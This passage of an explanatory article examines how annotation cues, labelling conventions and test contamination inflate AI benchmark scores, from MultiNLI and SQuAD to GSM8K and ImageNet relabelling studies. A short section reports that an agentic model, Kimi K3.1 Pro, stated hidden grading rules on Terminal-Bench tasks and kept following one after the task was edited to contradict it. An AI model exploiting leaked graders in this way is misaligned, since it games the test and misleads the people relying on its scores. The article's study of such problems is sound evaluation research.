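The researchers also tested eight language models. Every system that answered directly, including RoBERTa, kept between 36% and 72% on MultiNLI and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MultiNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, didn't follow this pattern, keeping 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. One reasoning model and 400 items per test are too few to tell whether reasoning made the difference.

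Damaged sentences also made many models favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items with the nouns removed, compared with 52% of intact items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score across all items before choosing the model's answer, which raised DeepSeek's *R* from 22 to 49. They couldn't do this for Grok or Mistral Large 3, so Mistral's 36%, the lowest figure in the MultiNLI range, may be too low.

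The contrast between the two benchmarks is consistent with MultiNLI having more cues, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. ANLI has longer passages, and many of its items depend on dates and quantities. When the researchers deleted numerals, the four models they ran themselves lost 2% to 4% of their above-chance score on MultiNLI and 29% to 35% on ANLI. Nouns may also matter more to ANLI's items.

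A high *R* can also come from knowledge. In BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance after the researchers removed the evidence passages. A simple classifier found no useful cues in the questions, so the models most likely knew many of the answers.

Comparing items within MultiNLI avoids some of these problems. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, and counted the items it labelled correctly as having obvious cues. With the nouns removed, the three language models that did best lost 2.0 to 7.5 fewer points on these items than on the rest. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed function words such as "not" and "no", the same three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 more points on the items with obvious cues than on the rest. The other models did not consistently show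 this pattern, and GPT-4o lost more on the items with obvious cues when the nouns were removed.

### New items with and without cues

The most direct test, by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, used 368 new items. The premises came from Wikipedia text added after 1 September 2026, so no model could have memorised the items. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were not among the models tested, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For one, they were given MultiNLI's instructions and examples from its training data. For the other, their instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the items, 168 in MultiNLI's style and 148 in the cue-free style remained. The other 52 items paired sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

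The table gives the scores on intact items and the values of *R* after each kind of deletion.

| Model | Intact: MultiNLI style | Intact: cue-free | *R*, no nouns: MultiNLI style | *R*, no nouns: cue-free | *R*, only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | *R*, only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
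| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their score on the items in MultiNLI's style. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. This reversal is the strongest evidence in the study, because if one set were just easier or more natural, it should have had the advantage both times.

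The reversal still doesn't prove that the models take shortcuts, because a word like "not" can be both a cue and part of the meaning. "The company did not sign" contradicts "The company signed", and deleting "not" removes both the cue and the contradiction. About 39% of the contradictions in MultiNLI's style contain a negation word and none of the cue-free ones do, so careful readers might also depend more on function words in the MultiNLI-style set.

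Another comparison supports the shortcut explanation more directly. When nouns were removed, scores fell 11 to 28 points less on the MultiNLI-style items that a classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone than on the others. The difference appeared in all eight models and was statistically clear in seven. A hypothesis that lets a classifier predict the label without the premise counts as a cue here, whatever its words mean.

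All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can do the task when the best-known cues are missing. A model may use cues and also draw the inference, even on the same item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that understanding the sentences is enough for a high score on MultiNLI but isn't necessary.

These scores also give a rough idea of how much cues help a capable model. The models scored 0.8 to 5.0 points higher on the intact items in MultiNLI's style, or 3.0 on average. That is much less than the results without nouns might suggest, but it is similar to the best SNLI model's 4.1-point lead over individual annotators.

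The estimate is fragile because each cue-free item changes the score by 0.7 points, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer, which may make them harder. Most items were labeled by only one of the 14 volunteers, none of whom was a native English speaker, and the volunteers spent 21 seconds or less on half of the items. Their labels matched the intended ones 85.6% of the time, and the researchers kept only the items where the labels matched. Human accuracy is therefore 100% on both sets, so this experiment can't show whether people would also have scored three points lower on the cue-free items.

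## How much does a model gain from having seen the benchmark's labels?

Altering the items is one way to find out what a model relies on. Another is to keep the items fixed and vary how many of the annotators' labels the model has seen. If a benchmark has labeling conventions, a model that has seen its labels should outscore an equally capable model that hasn't. But it should also score higher if the labels simply taught it the task, and the main difficulty is telling these two effects apart.

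### Telling a model who wrote the question

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* compares BERT models trained with and without a code identifying each item's writer, on three datasets. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test. The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. Each MultiNLI worker wrote hypotheses for all three labels, so the code alone is almost no help in predicting the answer. It must have helped BERT interpret each worker's wording.

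The 1.6-point gain on MultiNLI may understate how much writers' habits matter, because BERT can partly recognise writers without a code that identifies them. When the researchers trained it to identify the most productive writers, it reached an F1 score of 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. On MultiNLI, which had 380 writers, it stayed below 0.5. Adding the code also can't reveal a habit that all the writers share, because the code only distinguishes one writer from another.

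The largest fall in accuracy on OpenBookQA questions by unfamiliar writers, the 23 points mentioned earlier, came from a group of writers who had contributed only about 44 questions. Still, accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five groups tested. On MultiNLI, it fell for three of five groups, by at most 4.6 points.

To check whether the unfamiliar writers' questions were just harder, the researchers took some of the most productive writers, kept all their questions out of the training data, and then moved 10% to 30% of them back in. Accuracy on the writers' remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, whereas it should have stayed low if those questions were just harder. Some of that gain may come from shared subject matter rather than style. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, so any convention that lifts scores there is probably one that most of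 its writers share.

### Replacing trained models with an untrained one

Labelling conventions are easier to see in a much larger comparison by Šuppa and Kopčan. They replaced the classifiers and other predictors from 24 papers with the zero-shot model Jev on 46 test sets, keeping the same items and scoring rules. Jev's questions contained no labelled examples. They used the papers' own instructions and label definitions, except where the original predictor had been given only label names. Jev counted as matching a method if it scored at most 0.5 points lower.

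Jev matched or beat the original method on all 8 test sets where that method had not trained on the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. In two of those 4, the original method had used just a few labelled examples. But the two groups of tasks also differ. The 8 are mostly single judgments, such as whether a statement is factual, while some of the 38 have hundreds of possible labels.

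Šuppa and Kopčan sorted the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short by main cause. They attributed 18 to an unstated annotation convention, 4 to a very large or opaque set of labels and 1 to Jev's rounding of probabilities, and left 11 as other or unclear. The median shortfall among the 18 was about 18 points, although the test sets use different measures. Models from three other companies were tested on 17 of these test sets and also fell short on all of them, so the problem isn't unique to Jev.

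The 18 diagnoses that cite label conventions are uncertain, and only 5 of them are rated high confidence. A language model drafted all 34 causes, and one of the researchers checked them and changed 7. The rule for assigning this cause was also generous, because it only required that the labels' meaning depend on the dataset's guidelines.

Šuppa and Kopčan therefore tested the explanation directly. They had already used a language model to improve Jev's questions by studying its mistakes on labelled examples. Twenty of the resulting question sets contained sentences that stated a convention, 65 in all. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised scores by an average of 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.4. Both versions had been adjusted for how often annotators used each label, so that adjustment doesn't account for the gain. Four of the 20 sets gained more than 7 points,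 and five scored lower.

Deleting the sentences from the improved questions lowered scores by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The drop was also not significantly larger than the drop from deleting the same amount of other text. Jev may have been able to infer the conventions from the remaining text, since some of the questions also included labelled examples.

The improved questions as a whole added 14.4 points, so stating the conventions added about a sixth as much. That probably understates the effect of conventions in general, because many are hard to put into a sentence. For instance, an annotator's sense of when a tweet is too critical to count as neutral is easier to convey with examples than with a definition.

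### What 500 labels teach

Using 400 labelled examples to adjust how readily Jev uses each label, without changing the questions, closed a median 23% of the gap to the papers' methods. Using the improved questions and feeding Jev's answers into a small statistical classifier closed 72%. Fine-tuning the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 500 labels closed 97%. The table shows five of the 13 comparisons behind these medians. The scores are F1 averaged over the labels, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

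| Task | Jev, no labels | Jev, adjusted | Qwen, 500 labels | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate (which of six kinds?) | 41.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| EZ-STANCE A (what stance does a tweet take?) | 60.7 | 62.0 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| LifeTox (is a piece of advice safe?) | 78.4 | 82.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Re3-Sci (why did a scientist make an edit?) | 66.7 | 68.1 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| INLI (inference with implied meanings) | 76.8 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 92.4 |

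The 97% overstates the effect of the labels. The gap is measured from Jev's score rather than Qwen's, so part of the improvement may come from changing the model. Choosing the training settings took several hundred more labels. Šuppa and Kopčan also picked 8 of the 13 comparisons because conventions seemed to explain a large gap. They had to reconstruct the test set for the implicit hate posts, so Qwen's lead over the original method on those posts means little.

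Even so, a model of this size presumably knows what unsafe advice is before it sees any labelled examples, so a gain of 18 points from only 500 looks more like learning where annotators draw the line between safe and unsafe advice. On INLI, by contrast, 500 labels closed only 58% of the gap, and the remaining improvement seems to need far more examples, as we'd expect if the model were learning a real skill. But the speed of learning is weak evidence, because fine-tuning can also bring out an ability the model already had, and a writing cue may be just as quick to learn as a convention.

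None of these scores can be called above-human, because the comparison includes no people. They show that seeing a benchmark's labels raises a model's score by many points, though some of the trained models may still be far worse than a careful reader. Even a sixth of an 18-point gap is 3 points, which is more than the best system's lead over people on RTE or CommitmentBank. The practised readers who outscored SQuAD's crowdworkers by 3.9 points had also studied 500 labelled examples, which may explain part of their lead.

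### How a zero-shot model can have seen the labels

Even a model tested zero-shot may have seen thousands of the benchmark's labelled examples in training. This can happen during instruction tuning, when developers train a model on solved examples of many tasks so that it follows instructions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) points out that many influential instruction datasets contain or draw on benchmarks' training sets. The developers of some newer models also add instruction data during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly by checking which mixtures led to better benchmark scores.

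Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test items. To measure its effect, they tested 56 base models, which had been pretrained but not tuned for chat, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They then fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

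Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' advantage disappeared because the older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

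The advantage of newer models over older ones depends on the test format. Researchers usually score ARC and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each answer, and newer models had no clear advantage when scored this way. A large advantage appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and had the models choose a letter, as in MMLU. Scoring MMLU by the full text of each answer removed the advantage there. Newer models therefore seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests rather than more knowledgeable, and memorised test items are unlikely to be the main reason for their advantage.

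Practice at choosing a letter mostly removes a handicap rather than giving a model an advantage over people, who already know how to do it. Practice on a benchmark's own training set, however, teaches a model that benchmark's conventions, just as deliberate fine-tuning would. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model has had such practice, since developers rarely publish their training data. It might explain why Qwen3.8-27B did so much better than Grok 4.7 on MultiNLI but not on Adversarial NLI. Šuppa and Kopčan did not test their models for contamination either.

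### Remembering an answer or learning a rule

Contamination can lead a model to memorise test items, which can help only with those items, or to learn a labelling convention, which helps with every item of the same kind, including ones not yet written. Most contamination tests look for memorised items, but memorising an item may not raise a model's score. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes a distinction from earlier work between memorisation, the ability to reproduce an item, and exploitation, the ability to answer it correctly because the model has seen it.

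Many test items are easy to find online. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched several large collections of web text for the questions or passages of 24 benchmarks. They called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its overlapping 50-character strings turned up. In one collection that developers use for training, 27.7% of MMLU items were dirty, compared with 40.1% for SQuAD, 0.2% for GSM8K and none for HellaSwag. The SQuAD figure is less alarming than it looks because the researchers searched for passages rather than questions in reading tests, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. Across all benchmarks, they judged that 82.6% of the dirty items in this collection appeared with their answers.

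A search for exact matches can also miss a leak. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites work in which such searches missed paraphrased test items and a benchmark's content leaked indirectly through other datasets.

Test items that a model saw only once in training may be hard to detect. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same text, except that one model in each pair also saw test items between 1 and 256 times. They then measured how well several detectors separated the inserted items from the rest. The detectors' AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56 for items seen once, where 0.5 is guessing, and close to 1 for items seen at least 64 times.

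Wei and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately insert a few test items, learn from them how memorisation looks in their model, and correct the score. Dropping the memorised items isn't always enough, because the remaining items may be easier. One of their estimators is

corrected score = (1/*n*) Σ [*m<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *m<sub>i</sub>*)*y<sub>i</sub>*]

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model saw item *i*, *k<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that it would have answered correctly anyway, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it did answer correctly and 0 if it didn't. A right answer to an item that the model almost certainly saw (*m* = 0.9) and had an even chance of solving (*k* = 0.5) counts as 0.55 of a point.

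Contamination can be extreme. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which four base models answered benchmark questions and then kept writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test set, complete with their answers. It reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

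That penalty greatly overstates what ERNIE gained, since it would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. According to the published figures, ERNIE got 98.8% of the leaked items and 97.3% of the others right on OpenBookQA, and 92.4% and 86.5% on GSM8K. If the other items were clean and equally hard, leakage added about 1 point to the OpenBookQA score and 5 to the GSM8K score. The true gain is larger if ERNIE also memorised items that it didn't write out, which it may have done.

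Some exposure is harder to classify. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agentic model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, although the task doesn't mention them. It stated possible hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on 1 of 63.

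A hidden grading rule is much like a label convention, because it decides which answers count as correct and an outsider can't know it. But vocal ranges are in any harmony textbook, so the model could be using ordinary knowledge in this example. Ordinary knowledge is a harder explanation to defend for an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after researchers edited the task to contradict it.

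### Guessing the missing words

Researchers who can't see a model's training data often test whether it can complete a benchmark item. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with six models on 513 MMLU questions. One version of the test hid a wrong answer option, and the other hid the longest content word in the question. They flagged a question as contaminated if the model supplied at least half the words of the missing option or the exact missing word. On average they flagged 72.5% of the questions and took this as strong evidence that the models had memorised most of the test.

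However, a model can often work out the missing part from the rest of the item. One MMLU question is about a company that gives its customers more time to pay. Two of the options are "an increase in the average collection period" and "an increase in sales". If the second is hidden, a model that copies the pattern and writes "an increase in costs" gets three of the four words right and counts as contaminated. Missing words can be just as predictable, since a model can write "measurement" after "unit of" without having seen the science question before.

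The researchers compared their results with random guessing, which would score close to zero. A much better comparison is with questions the model can't have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three models guessed hidden options far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests some memorisation, though the new questions may also have less predictable options. For image captions, *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) proposes translating the caption into Chinese and back, then checking whether the model is better at restoring words in the original than in the back-translated version.

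*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines tests for memorisation that give a model the start of a maths problem and check whether it can write the rest. When models saw the first 80% and only a few words were missing, they sometimes succeeded even on problems published after their training. With 40% to 60% of the problem shown, exact completion produced no such false alarms. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in one well-known maths test from the first 60%, so memorisation is the likely explanation there.

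Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions. The six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described people and things instead of naming them. The researchers attribute the 7-point drop to reliance on familiar wording. But having to work out who or what a description refers to would make a question harder for people as well.

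The figures need to be read with care, because the drop is 7.0 points when averaged over models but 11.5 when averaged over subjects, and the two should be almost equal. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions and never restored a hidden option or word exactly, yet it matched at least half the words of 76.6% of the options. The researchers call this distributed memorisation, but a simpler possibility is that the scoring program misread the model's long answers. They also estimated, rather than measured, that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found online and then by a fixed 0.4.

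### Fresh copies of old tests

A new test of the same kind avoids most of these problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems commissioned to match GSM8K. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from language models. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

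The new problems closely matched those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in other models' scores on the new problems.

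Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests partial memorisation. Even the affected models could do the task, though. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

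Changing existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops could come from overfitting or from the altered tasks being harder. It is unclear which, because neither people nor models known to be uncontaminated took both versions.

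A new test set that closely copies the original removes the benefit of memorised answers. But annotators who imitate the old items and follow the old instructions are likely to reproduce the old labelling habits, so a model that has learned those habits still gains from them. This matters little for GSM8K, where arithmetic determines the answer, but much more for SQuAD, where annotators decide how long an answer should be. On the new Wikipedia questions described earlier, XLNet and the practised human test-takers lost almost the same number of points, which gives no sign that the model had memorised the old test. Both still benefited on the new questions from what they had learned about SQuAD's annotators.

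## What happened to ImageNet scores when the labels were redone?

Rescoring, which changes only the gold labels, is another way to measure how much models gain from annotators' habits. Researchers have done this several times for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that range from terrier breeds to space bars. They usually test on its 50,000 validation images because the labels of the official test set are not public. The leading models are trained on the labels of more than a million other images, which were labeled through much the same process.

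### How a search term became a gold label

ImageNet's designers took their classes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and entered the names of each class into several search engines. The search term became the proposed label of every image it found. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw a grid of images with a description of one class, and selected those that contained an object of that class, ignoring any clutter. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the workers only confirmed or rejected a proposed label, without choosing among the 1,000 classes or knowing what the others were.

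When a photograph shows several objects, the gold label is therefore the one somebody searched for. Tsipras and colleagues gave new annotators 10,000 of the images with a short list of plausible labels for each, and asked them to label every object and pick the main one. They found 2,156 images with objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the gold label. For example, the gold label may be "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, when the more prominent object is a military uniform.

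The process also produced classes that nobody can tell apart. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, explain how "sunglasses" and "sunglass" became separate classes. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but both classes contain ordinary sunglasses. "Laptop" and "notebook" overlap in the same way. The "tiger cat" class includes striped house cats, South American wild cats and actual tigers, although tigers have a class of their own.

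A model can learn to separate two such classes only if the searches for them returned different kinds of pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found some pairs that annotators confuse but models distinguish well, and others on which no model did much better than chance. Models can gain an advantage over people only on the first kind of pair.

### Newer models gained less on new labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. From 19 models, they chose six whose suggested labels included 97% of the right ones on 256 images labelled by experts. They kept an image's original label without human review if all six models agreed with it, which happened for about half of the images. For the other 24,889, five annotators saw up to eight suggested labels at a time and said whether each object was present. A statistical method then combined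 their answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators.

The relabeling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues dropped the 3,163 images left without a label. Under their new measure, ReaL accuracy, a prediction is correct if it matches any of an image's labels. All six models had trained on ImageNet's labels, so a mistake that all six had learned would have stayed in the new labels without being checked.

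Beyer and colleagues then compared their models' scores on the original and new labels. Each additional point on the original labels was associated with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Two of the best models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 88.4% and 87.6% on the original labels, but both scored 90.5% on the new ones.

Learned conventions would explain this, because a model that gets better at guessing the search term scores higher on the original labels but not on labels that accept any visible object. But the new labels may also have missed some real progress. Many of strong models' remaining errors involve similar animals, which Beyer and colleagues warn their annotators often couldn't tell apart.

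A more direct test is to measure how often a model gives the original label when several labels are right. "Desktop computer" is an extreme case, since most of its images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and VGG-16, a much older model, 60.0%. Across 253 classes with frequent overlaps, the best models consistently did better than random choice.

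Beating random choice is weak evidence here, because a person who simply named the most prominent object might also match the search term more often than random choice would. The 650 images whose main object differs from the original ImageNet label are a better test, since naming the main object never gives the original label. Tsipras and colleagues found that models still gave the original label on these images much more often than random choice would. The models must therefore have learned something about how ImageNet's labels were chosen, such as that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube".

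The original labels scored 90.0% against the new ones, slightly lower than Noisy Student's score. The difference is only about 250 images, but it suggests that models trained on the original labels had averaged away some of the annotators' mistakes while also learning their conventions.

### People do better when any valid label counts

The annotators recruited by Tsipras and colleagues chose a main object that matched the original label on only about 80% of images, even though that label was on the short list they chose from. Noisy Student's 88.4% looks clearly better than that human score, but the comparison changes when any valid label counts as correct.

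In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) measured human accuracy by labelling images themselves. The well-known human baseline of 2015 came from one person who labelled 1,500 images and got credit if any of five guesses was right. Shankar and colleagues allowed one guess but accepted any valid label. To find the valid labels, three of them reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images. Five of them then trained for two months and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. Each labelled 2,000 images in about 36 hours.

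The best of the five people scored 97.3% on the original images, the others scored between 91.9% and 96.2%, and the best model scored 95.5%. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, all five people beat that model, scoring 97.0% to 99.1% against its 95.0%. There were only ten images that all five people got wrong, and nine of those showed dogs.

Half the images came from ImageNetV2, a newer test set made by closely following ImageNet's original process. Model accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower on these images, while each person's accuracy changed by less than a point. Any valid label counted as correct, so conventions about which object to name can't explain the models' drop.

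The human scores may be slightly too high. The five test-takers also decided which labels were valid, so any view they shared about the border between two classes counted in their favour. However, they judged the answers without being told which were their own, and the best score came from someone who hadn't worked on the first round of labels. They had studied up to 100 training images per class, so they knew many of ImageNet's conventions. This preparation may partly explain their high scores, as with the practised readers on SQuAD, and so may the fairer scoring.

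Models have since caught up. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that the best models score above 97% when any valid label counts. Nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" they reviewed were valid answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

### Do better models repeat more of the errors?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) tested whether larger models reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones. They used the ResNet-50 model to flag 5,440 validation images whose labels looked wrong. Five workers then saw each image with its original label and the label ResNet-50 predicted. For 2,916 images, fewer than three workers accepted the original label, and for 1,428 of those, a majority chose ResNet-50's label instead.

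Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the 1,428 corrected images alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

The way the images were chosen could produce much of the reversal, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks that large models learn more of the annotators' errors. The images were chosen because ResNet-50's predictions differed from their labels, and the corrections also came from ResNet-50. Models that make similar predictions, as ResNet-18 probably does, would then do badly on the original labels and well on the corrected ones. ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues don't discuss this possibility in their main analysis, though they leave the cause of the reversal open.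 A fairer test needs corrections that don't depend on one model's predictions.

### The relabelling of 2026

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch. Seven annotators worked through related classes together, studying the pictures in each class and writing definitions before labelling anything. They first tried to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how far each annotator zoomed in, so they instead drew a box around every object a viewer would notice at once.

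The people who redid the labels judged about 12% of the original ones wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images needed more than one label. The table shows that a difference of ten points or more on the old labels can shrink on the new ones. It covers the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. The last column divides each model's gain by its original error rate.

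| Model | Source of its class labels | Original labels | New labels | Gain in points | Gain as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | none from ImageNet (zero-shot) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 | 21% |
| Gemma 4 | zero-shot | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | zero-shot | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 | 19% |
| SigLIP | zero-shot | 84.9% | 87.9% | 3.0 | 20% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | zero-shot | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 | 17% |
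| DINOv3 | looks up similar ImageNet training images | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 | 9% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet training | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 | 9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet training | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 | 7% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet training | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 1% |

The first three are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 measure how well a class name fits an image.

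This pattern would follow if label-trained models had learned the conventions of the original labels. A model's gain from relabeling is the share of images on which its answer becomes right, minus the share on which it becomes wrong. When the original label names one of several visible objects, a zero-shot model often names another and gains credit under the new labels. A label-trained model usually already gave the original label, so it has little to gain. When the original label is wrong, a label-trained model that repeated it loses credit.

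The published figures also give a rough minimum for how often EVA-02 repeated wrong labels. When the original label is valid, matching it means giving a valid answer, so EVA-02's valid answers on those images limit how many labels it could have matched. These matches account for at most 88.5 of its 91.3 points on the original labels. The other 2.9 points or more must come from the 8.6% of images whose original label is wrong, so EVA-02 gave the same wrong label on at least a third of them. The same calculation gives minimums of 27% for EfficientNet-L2 and 21% for EfficientNetV2, but none above zero for the multimodal language models. Because these are only minimums, they don't prove that the better label-trained models repeat more errors, but they fit what Northcutt and colleagues suspected.

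EVA-02's original score is also suspiciously high for a model that only recognises objects. A perfect observer who always named the main object would lose about 6.5 points on images like the 650 described earlier. Another 5.7% of images have a single valid label, which differs from the original. If these groups barely overlap, that observer would score about 88% on the original labels, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 both score higher. The estimate combines two teams' judgments, so it could easily be off by a few points.

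### Other explanations for the unequal gains

The multimodal language models started with many more errors, so relabeling could turn more of their answers from wrong to right. Models with similar starting scores make a fairer comparison. The largest SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 models all scored about 87% on the original labels, but SigLIP 2 gained 2.3 points and the other two gained 1.2 each. Zero-shot models therefore still gained more than label-trained ones, but by about one point rather than four or five. In proportion to their errors, zero-shot models gained roughly twice as much as label-trained ones, or more.

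*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) also compares two versions of DINOv3, using an earlier set of the new labels that covered 625 classes. The version that chose the class name that best fit the image gained 4.1 points from the new labels, while the version that took its answer from the 11 most similar ImageNet training images gained 1.4. The versions differ in size, and the first started about three points lower, but the contrast suggests that how much a model gains depends on whether it has access to ImageNet's training labels rather than on the kind of model.

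Accepting several answers helps any model that doesn't know which one the original label names. This is one way a convention affects scores, but the gains are weak evidence of whether models repeat wrong labels. Testing that requires images with only one valid answer. On 2,763 such images whose original label was wrong, the multimodal language models matched Volkov and colleagues' labels about 46% of the time, and the models trained on ImageNet's labels did so about 36% of the time. On images with one valid answer and a correct original label, the multimodal language models scored 77% to 81% and the others scored 94% to 97%.

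A more serious worry is that language models helped make the new labels. In the first phase, Volkov and colleagues' annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model similar to SigLIP, and from an object detector. In the second phase, still under way when the paper appeared, they saw answers from multimodal language models.

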